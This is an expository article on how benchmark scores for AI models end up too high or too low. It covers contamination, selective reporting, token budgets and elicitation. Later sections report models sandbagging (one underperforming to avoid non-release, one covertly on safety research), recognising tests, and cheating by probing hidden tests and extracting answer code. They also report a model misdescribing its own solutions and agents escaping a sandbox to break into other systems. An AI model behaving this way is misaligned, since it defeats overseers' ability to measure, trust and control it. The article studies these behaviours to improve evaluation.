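A filter that searches for matching words will miss a question that someone has reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", training items from which a model could learn to solve a test question even if the two share no wording. They used numerical representations of meaning to find the closest matches and an AI judge to check them. At least 76% of the competition problems in the CodeForces test set had a duplicate, and so did every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

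This definition is broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a common exercise for people learning to program. A model that learned to do this from other people's code has arguably just learned some programming, so the high rate of duplicates doesn't by itself mean that scores are inflated.

The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote four reworded versions of each question in one half of MuSR, a 250-question reasoning benchmark. They mixed these into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, where each question appeared about as often as a typical MBPP problem does in Olmo 3's data. Three models fine-tuned on this mixture scored 13 to 17 points higher on the reworded half of the benchmark than models fine-tuned without the reworded versions, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half.

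The gain on the other half is a serious problem for correction, because dropping the leaked questions from the test would not remove it. Some of that gain may be real ability, though, because training on MBPP duplicates also raised scores on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%. Olmo 3 showed no gain on a related detective-story test, but its score there was close to chance. Part of Olmo 3's gain on MuSR also came from the comparison model getting worse during its fine-tuning.

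In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (January 2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result. They trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems that require a written solution. Ten copies or fewer hardly changed scores, while about a hundred raised them to near the maximum. The gain vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

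The two results are compatible. Without the leak, Schaeffer's models could solve almost no MATH problems, so they could gain only by reciting solutions, while Spiesberger's models could already answer about half of the MuSR questions or more. The test format also matters. Reciting a long written solution without a mistake is harder than picking the right answer from a few options, and four copies of a leaked multiple-choice question were enough for a model to benefit in Bordt's experiments.

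A filter that matches words should also miss translated test questions. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) group translations with exact copies because keeping the test secret would have prevented both. They don't estimate how much translations raise scores, so for now a list of errors has to include translations as a known cause without giving the size of their effect.

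### Rewriting a test from scratch

The most direct way to measure inflation from leaks is to write a new, equally hard test and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k. Human writers produced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems with a similar number of steps and answers of similar size. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems or 4.36 of the new ones. Two models that predate GSM8k and so couldn't have trained on it did about equally well on both sets.

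Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new test, GSM1k. The models with the largest drops could still reason. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6% but solved over half of the new problems. If GSM1k is slightly easier than the old test, as the human results suggest, the drops slightly understate how much the old scores were inflated.

The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' developers filtered their data more carefully or, more likely in their view, that the models could solve the problems without memorized answers. A ceiling effect may also have hidden some inflation, because the best models scored above 95% on GSM8k. At 95%, an inflation of 0.4 on the logit scale adds only 1.6 points.

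Leaks didn't explain all the drops. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the most inflated scores gave that text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained on similar data or used GSM8k scores to choose which version to release.

A 2026 successor to GSM1k found larger gaps in agents that write software. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and updates the tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, which are drops of 0.63 and 0.89 on the logit scale. These drops measure inflation only if the altered tasks are no harder than the originals. GSM1k had human solving times and a model too old to have seen the originals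 to help check this, but the rerun had neither. If the altered tasks were harder by the same amount for both models, the increase would cancel in the difference between their drops, as weather cancels between neighbouring stations, but with 89 tasks that difference is too small to be reliable.

### Keeping the best of several results

Contamination changes the model, but a developer can also raise a score without touching the model by running the test several times and publishing the best result. Suppose a developer tries *N* equally good prompts, and each measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one score lies less than *z* standard deviations above the truth, the chance that all *N* do is Φ(*z*)^*N*. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score, and averaging over that distribution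 gives

expected gain = *σ* × ∫ *z* *N* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*N*−1) d*z*,

where φ is the bell curve. The integral depends only on the number of prompts.

| Prompts tried | Value of the integral | Expected gain if *σ* is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

A standard deviation of 1.5 points is typical of a test with about 1,100 questions and a score near 50%. Selecting the highest-scoring prompt turns some of the noise *e* into an upward error *u*. This error is smaller when all the prompts are tested on the same questions, because their scores then rise and fall together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the error is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

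Going from one prompt to ten adds 2.3 points, but going from ten to a hundred adds only another 1.5. Selection will therefore usually cause a jump in a record when developers start using it, and add little to the trend afterwards.

Some prompts really are better than others, and finding a good one is part of elicitation. Suppose the prompts' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of the same noise. The best of ten measured scores will then be 2.8 points above the average prompt's true score, with 0.9 points coming from a better prompt and 1.9 from luck. If a developer chooses the prompt by its test score, the published score includes both gains. If the developer chooses it on separate practice tasks and then runs it once on the test, the score doesn't include the luck from the selection and is a fair measure of what the model can do with that prompt. METR uses a separate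 practice set for this purpose.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

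Singh's team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The team also simulated the gain from picking the best variant, and reported about 100 points for ten variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since many of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

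Arena is closer to the truth about the effect of luck alone. The ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. By the formula above, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points, and the gain would shrink with more votes. New votes also dilute the luck, which can't happen with a fixed set of questions. Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. But if 3,000 lucky votes stay in the average, 2,000 new ones remove only two fifths of the error.

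But variants also differ in ways that aren't luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the developer releases the model that won. For Llama 4, Meta entered an experimental version that it had customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was adding the publicly available version separately. More votes on the experimental version would have made its rating more precise, but that rating still wouldn't have applied to the public version.

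### Cases where the sign flips

None of these errors raises every score. The best of ten equally good runs falls below the true value about one time in a thousand, when all ten do. Memorization can also fail to raise a score. In the experiment with six leaked benchmarks, training on three copies of the math contest AMC23 left the score unchanged at 77.5%. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, one combination of rewordings lowered Olmo 3's accuracy by nearly 9 points, perhaps because the reworded puzzles differed too much from the originals.

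Memorization can also hurt a model when the task changes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an earlier test in which Kimi K3.1 received edited instructions that contradicted a grading rule it had memorized, and the model kept applying the old rule. A drop in score on an altered test can therefore overstate how much memorization inflated the original score. Suppose a model would score 70% on both versions without a leak. If memorization raises its score to 80% on the original and lowers it to 65% on the altered version, the gap is 15 points, but the original score is inflated by only 10. This effect could explain some of the MaxxBench drops.

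Removing too much test-like material has different effects depending on who does it. An evaluator who marks every leaked question wrong pushes the measured score below the model's ability. A developer who deletes everything resembling a test from the training data may produce a model that is worse at the subject. The lower score is then accurate, though a less cautious developer could have built a better model.

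Some errors lower the scores developers publish. Schaeffer and colleagues found that widely used evaluation software had marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions wrong, so anyone who relied on it would have reported scores that were too low. Developers also have less reason to search for good prompts for a competitor's model than for their own, so a comparison table can overstate their model's ability and understate the competitor's.

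When correcting a record, it is reasonable to assume that contamination and selection raise scores on average across many models and benchmarks. But a correction that forced the error to be positive for every model on every benchmark would be wrong in some cases.

### Public and private tests

Keeping the questions secret is a way to prevent leaks, but it creates other problems, which Truong, Wang and colleagues describe in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Outsiders can't check a secret test for wrong answers or bias, and a company that runs one may also sell services to the developers it ranks. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. The researchers recommend keeping the questions private while publishing what the test measures, how it scores answers and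 the evidence that it works, much as the College Board does for the SAT, an American college admission test.

Keeping a test private also prevents only some leaks. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato distinguish five ways a model can get answers without the ability a test is meant to measure. Privacy blocks only training on the questions themselves. A private medical test based on published case reports can still fail, because the reports may be in the training data. A forecasting question can fail too, if the model trained on later news that reveals the outcome. A model may also know the template behind a new question so well that it can skip the intended reasoning.

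The remaining route is for an agent to find the answers during the test, in leftover files or on the web. Cutting off the network usually helps, but in July 2026 models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI first said the breach had reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the attack was aimed at the scoring system. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators must check every run for agents finding the answers, since no benchmark can guarantee in advance that they won't. None of the 41 evaluation documents they audited addressed all five routes, although the two people coding the documents often disagreed.

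A private test becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models a developer who doesn't know which tasks an evaluator will pick, so the best strategy is to improve the model broadly. Each round reveals some tasks, which lets the developer start to specialize. In one version of their model, the upper limit on the resulting loss grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *F* is the number that exist. If an evaluator draws 50 tasks a month from 1,000, the limit reaches a third of its maximum after ten months and half after twenty. Drawing fewer tasks slows this growth but makes each score noisier, since halving the number of tasks roughly doubles the variance.

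Zhang's team kept the GSM1k problems private but promised to publish them by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95%. They also held back extra problems to release later, in case the main set leaked through the companies' servers.

Another option is to use only questions written after a model's training data ends. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that the newest models from Anthropic and xAI have training data running to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of usable questions. DeepSeek, Moonshot and some other developers give no end date, so an evaluator would first have to estimate one. Each new batch of questions may also be a little easier or harder than the last, which can cause a break in the record.

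## Listing the errors that lower scores

Secret or newly written questions keep leaks from affecting a score, but a model can still score below its ability on them. The evaluator may choose an unsuitable scaffold, stop the model too early, or reach it through a faulty server. The model may refuse to answer or underperform on purpose. These all belong to the term *d* in the measurement equation. However, a plain scaffold or a small budget counts as an error only when the target is the best elicited performance.

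### Prompts, scaffolds and servers

Prompt wording now matters little on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Different prompts and sampling settings gave average scores between 74% and 80%. On such a short test, the standard error of one run is about 3 points, so chance could explain the whole spread.

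Scaffolds affect scores much more. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The programming interface used to access a model can also matter. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and a widely used standard one on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user.

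The largest differences come from hosting. Evaluators often test open models on outside companies' servers, and some of these companies run the models incorrectly. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers. The Decoder reports that the model scored around 80% on two of them and below 40% on two others. The gap is at least 1.8 on the logit scale, about twice the largest drop agents showed on the altered DeepSWE tasks. Some providers rejected requests when they were busy, and others cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. In another case, the service that forwarded requests to a provider didn't pass on the correct setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so all three reasoning levels gave the same score.

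Epoch AI deliberately counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't do for the scores it publishes. The gap therefore shows how much too low a careless evaluator's published scores might be. An evaluator who checks the logs can find most of these faults and rerun the questions. But providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models, and independent evaluators want to test new models immediately, so this error tends to be largest for the newest model in a record.

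Refusals are harder to handle because they are part of the product. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Evaluators who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal when the safeguards flagged a prompt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that they could count the refusal as a failure or have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead.

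According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's report, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench triggered a refusal and switched to the older model partway through. If an evaluator counted those runs as failures, Fable 5 couldn't score above 79.1%, however capable it was. With the switch, it scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on most coding tests, but that score comes from a mixture of two models. Either treatment is defensible for a record of ordinary use as long as it matches what users experience, but Mythos 5 is the right model to test for a record of the best elicited performance.

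### Token budgets

A model uses tokens at every step of a long task, and most evaluations stop it at a fixed number. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how much this limit lowers scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far higher token limits than usual. When a run grew too long for a model to process at once, the model summarized its earlier steps and continued. It could also submit an answer, reconsider it and submit again.

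| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
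| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. Performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, by contrast, multiplying the budget by more than 600 hardly helped. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

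Some of these gains would overstate the improvement in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give such feedback, but the protocol is more realistic for software, where a programmer with a good set of automatic tests can.

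A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 289 programming and hacking tasks. This minimum grows roughly in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person a minute requires thousands of tokens from a model, an hour-long task requires millions, and a week-long task requires billions. A cap therefore removes successes on long tasks, where they affect a time horizon most.

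AISI estimates that the best models can complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of 14 hours when given 50 million. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times larger would let the models complete tasks 20 to 70 times longer, depending on the exponent relating task length to tokens. The estimate rose only sevenfold, so the models' ability must have been limiting them too.

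The token budget also changes the trend. For models released over the past year, AISI's time horizons rise about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten AISI's earlier estimate of the doubling time, made at the smaller budget, from 4.7 months to about 2.9. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the shortfall from a fixed cap grows with each generation and makes progress look too slow. Steady improvement in elicitation makes progress look too fast.

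AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million cap and a simple scaffold for one of its records, though it acknowledges that both understate what models can do. Without the cap, models succeed at so many of the tasks that AISI can't compute a horizon. The capped record is a sound measure of performance under fixed conditions, and is misleading only if someone reads it as the most a determined attacker could achieve.

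Larger budgets are affordable for a single run, but the costs add up over many. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Six runs on each of 100 tasks would cost around $6,000. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last.

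McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a budget was large enough by dividing the gain in score from its last doubling by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, which gives the gain per tenfold increase. They call growth weak if this is below one point. If the last doubling raised a score from 40% to 43%, the rate is about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the final score clearly understates what the model can do. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still gaining more than one point per tenfold increase at 10 million tokens. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the score reflects what the model can do, because a better scaffold might make the curve rise again.

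### METR's elicitation procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines describe how to look for such shortfalls systematically. Evaluators first make sure the model can follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They then run it on a practice set of tasks and read its failures to see what went wrong.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with ability and a simple fix would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may have cut off part of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot such a failure, and the error should be in the same direction each time it recurs. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs fall between the two,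 where a fix for one task would cause trouble on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

On the practice set, the evaluators try to fix every cause of failure, or at least the five most important. On a separate test set, they then fix spurious failures but leave real ones alone. To fix a spurious failure, they can repair the problem and run the task again, continue from the point where it went wrong, or count the run as a success. Adjusting the scaffold to overcome real failures on the test set would make the score partly a result of luck, just as choosing a prompt on the test set does.

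This procedure can push scores up, because evaluators look for reasons to discount a run only when it failed. Suppose a model succeeds half the time, and the evaluators mistake a fifth of its real failures for spurious ones. Rerunning those raises the expected score from 50% to 55%, and counting them as successes instead raises it to 60%. METR's guidelines reduce this risk by asking for a written explanation of every failed run, which an outside reviewer can check against the transcript.

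METR currently runs each test task six times, which reduces noise, but not by much for any single task. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has only a 47% chance of solving it at least once in six runs, and six failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%. The overall estimate is far more precise because it covers over a hundred tasks. However, repeating a task doesn't correct failures that share a cause. If the scaffold garbles the instructions, all six runs fail for the same reason, so METR has to find the fault by reading transcripts. Too small a token budget can also be a shared cause, so METR checks for it afterwards.

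In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It also recommends having another team check this later by trying to find one. That check is valuable because METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet done a full evaluation by these rules.

### Why elicitation gives a lower bound

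However careful evaluators are, they can try only some of the feasible elicitation methods. Let *s*(*m*) be a model's true success rate with method *m*. The model's best elicited performance is the largest *s*(*m*) over all feasible methods, so the largest *s*(*m*) among the methods evaluators try is a lower bound on it. Trying more methods can raise this bound but can't show that no better method exists. Unlike a true success rate, a measured score can be too high because of leaked questions or lucky selection, so evaluators have to deal with those errors before they call it a lower bound.

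The bound also gets closer to the true value as people study a model. METR spends a week or two on a new model, which may run on servers that still have bugs. A year later, hosts have fixed the bugs and developers have built scaffolds that suit the model. In the following example, three models come out a year apart, and the best elicited performance rises by 1 each year on the logit scale. The shortfall is 0.5 when a model is new, 0.2 after one year and 0.1 after two.

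| | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True best performance | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Score at release | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Best score known today | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The scores at release are all too low, but they show the correct rise of 1 per year. The best scores known today are more accurate for the two older models, but they show a rise of 0.9 and then 0.7, as if progress were slowing. Updating old scores whenever a better scaffold appears therefore makes those scores more accurate but distorts the trend. To keep the trend accurate, a record should compare models at the same age and after similar effort, and list later improvements separately.

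Those later improvements also give a rough estimate of the shortfall at release. If teams returned to a dozen older models and raised their scores by 0.3 on average, it would be reasonable to expect at least a similar shortfall in the newest model. That estimate would probably be too small, because the teams wouldn't have found every improvement and AISI's results suggest that newer models have more to gain from a larger budget.

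### Deliberate underperformance

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, define sandbagging as strategic underperformance during an evaluation, initiated by either the developer or the model. A developer might do this to avoid rules that apply only to highly capable models. A model might underperform on a test of dangerous abilities because, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains, a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal.

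Weak elicitation and sandbagging both lower scores, but they call for different responses. The error from a poor scaffold is unintentional, so it affects harmless and dangerous tasks alike, and replacing the scaffold solves the problem. Sandbagging may affect only the tasks that have consequences, and the model may react to attempts to detect it. It is also hard to recognize. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging means scoring below one's capability, which the evaluator may not know.

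To study detection, researchers therefore build test models whose hidden ability they know. They train or instruct a model to underperform under certain conditions and keep a way to restore its full performance. They can then check whether a detection method finds the shortfall and how much of the lost performance it recovers.

AISI ran the most demanding experiment of this kind with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two small teams. The red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three that didn't. The blue team had to tell them apart without knowing how the red team had made them, but it could compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be honest. A classification was correct if the blue team gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging,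 or an honest model at most 50%.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It classified two out of five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that guessing would get right on average.

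These results don't give a detection rate for real models, because the experiment had only five models and one blue team, and the red team was working hard to mislead it. In an easier practice round, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the honest ones. The experiment is better evidence about developers deliberately hiding a model's ability than about sandbagging that arises by accident. A model that reasons openly about underperforming would probably be easier to catch.

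### Removing the shortfall without detecting it

Fine-tuning worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues trained each model on one correct solution, written by a stronger model, to a task from the test. This restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the tasks where they had underperformed. Training on solutions to other tasks was much less reliable.

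But the same training also helped some honest models, one of which gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond. On tic-tac-toe, several models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and the example included a winning sequence of moves. The attempt to correct a different error had therefore created a leak.

An evaluator can't treat the whole gain from fine-tuning as the amount of sandbagging. Sandbagging lowered one test model's score on a set of hacking tasks by about 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35, which would be far too large an estimate of the sandbagging. The extra 22 points may still belong in the record if it is meant to show what a determined user could get from the model, since such a user could fine-tune it too.

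Tice and colleagues tried a method that needs no correct solutions. They added random noise to a model's internal parameters, which normally makes the model worse. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability. For each model, they tested a hundred noise levels with five random draws and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for ordinary models and between 1.18 and about 10 for sandbagging ones. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right about 96% of the models left out of its training.

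Even ordinary models often had ratios slightly above 1, probably because the best of several hundred scores includes some luck. In the clearest case, Mistral Large (from the French company Mistral) underperformed after reading that a high score would prevent its release, although nobody had told it to. It solved two thirds of 30 math problems, and two noisy versions solved all 30. Luck can't explain that difference, because a model with a true success rate of two thirds would solve all 30 about once in 200,000 attempts.

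Noise was much less useful against the models in AISI's contest. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't, with so much variation that the two groups overlapped. The earlier success rate therefore applies mainly to simple forms of sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that detectors that read a model's internal activity also vary in accuracy from model to model and often fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on.

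The problem has since appeared outside such experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses evidence that an OpenAI model in general use does worse work on safety research without saying so. A record of its safety research ability would be too low, while a record of its ordinary programming ability might be unaffected.

### Models that recognize tests

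A model can underperform selectively only if it can tell which tasks matter. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real conversations and coding sessions. If given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

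All the models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so this measurement depended on which models' transcripts Li and colleagues included. They reduced this effect by partly rescaling the ratings within each group of transcripts, much as biologists correct for differences between batches of laboratory samples.

Models from different countries may be learning to recognize tests at different speeds. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of recognizing tests to nearly the American level within a few months. If recognizing tests lowered scores, a comparison of the two countries' progress over those months would be biased.

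The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes how a model performs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two experiments in which researchers added remarks about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removed them. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this changed how often models acted covertly, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

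However, a model can register that it is being tested without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent tests and real use differently in their internal activity. Editing a model's written reasoning wouldn't remove that internal difference.

In the first of two experiments that changed the information a model had about the test, METR planted false labels in some of its tasks. According to METR's report, as quoted by Ivanov, GPT-5 refused more often when a label described the task as a test of dangerous hacking abilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final answer. Such refusals directly lower a capability score.

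*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a second, more recent experiment, which added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one task. Less cheating also doesn't mean less ability, and its effect on the score depends on whether the evaluator counts cheating as success.

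### Whether a correction for sandbagging is possible

A thermometer that reads 0.4 °C too low beside a reference instrument will still read too low without it, so scientists can measure the offset once and use it to correct years of readings. But the size of a sandbagging error may depend on what the model can infer about the test, and an offset measured under one set of conditions may be wrong under another.

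*Propensities Please* comes close to measuring such an offset. Its models take the same tasks twice, once plainly and once with a note saying that the test measures dangerous capabilities. If a model scored 70% without the note and 55% with it, the note would have lowered its score by 15 points. But if the model was already underperforming on the plain version, the full shortfall would be larger. The comparison works only if the plain version seems harmless to the model, which is harder to arrange as models get better at recognizing tests.

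A model's attempt to game a test may also fail. Forkast describes a sandbagging test by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which the model tried to work out what the test measured. It got this completely wrong in about 70% of samples, so its strategies didn't serve their purpose. An evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't tell how large the error was or whether it raised or lowered them.

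According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the test. Capability evaluators don't have to withhold their results for this reason, because a model that can fake good behaviour still can't fake solving a hard problem. Once evaluators have ruled out leaks, cheating and luck, a success shows that the model has the ability even if it recognized the test, so the highest score that passes these checks is still a lower bound on what the model can do.

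To set an upper limit on how much ability a model is hiding, evaluators could make copies of it, train each copy to hide a known amount of ability, and measure how much their methods recover. METR's guidelines already suggest trying an evaluation on a model of this kind. If the methods recovered all but 3 points in every copy, the evaluators could say that sandbagging in the original would probably hide no more than 3 points, but only by assuming that it was similar to the planted sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that planted shortfalls may be easier to undo than ones that a model develops by itself. A lack of suspicious behaviour would not rule out sandbagging either. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

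Lower bounds alone also can't establish how fast models are improving. Suppose evaluators know only that last year's model can solve at least 40% of a set of tasks and this year's at least 60%. The improvement could be more or less than 20 points, and if the older model could solve 70%, there may have been none. To show a minimum rate of progress, evaluators need an upper bound for the older model. That is easier to get than one for the newer model, because people have had longer to study the older one and it is probably worse at recognizing tests. If they could show that the older model can solve at most 45%, they could conclude that progress was at least 15 points.

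## Errors whose direction depends on the scoring rule

A success is evidence of ability only if the model really did the task, and evaluators sometimes disagree about which successes to count. In June 2026, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated in many runs, and its estimated horizon was about 11 hours under one rule for scoring those runs and more than 270 hours under another.

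### Runs in which the model cheats

Reward hacking means passing a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended. METR calls this cheating, and counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

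| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. No task in METR's suite takes a human more than 30 hours, so a 270-hour horizon is an extrapolation far beyond the data.

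If a model succeeds honestly in 50 of 100 runs, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 20, its score depends on how the cheating runs are counted. Counting them as failures gives 50%, which is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which is too high unless it could have solved all of them honestly. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, which is correct only if the model would have honestly solved 62.5% of the tasks on which it cheated. Models probably cheat more when they are stuck, in which case leaving out the cheating runs makes the score too high. Leaving out these runs also gave METR no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the horizon.

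Counting cheating as failure suits a record of ordinary use, since a user who asked for a working program and got an exploit has nothing useful. For a record of the best elicited performance, it tends to give too low a value, because a determined user could close the loophole and try again. The result is a reliable lower bound only if the evaluator catches all the cheating. When peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2, some runs that the grader had marked as cheating looked at first like grader mistakes, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

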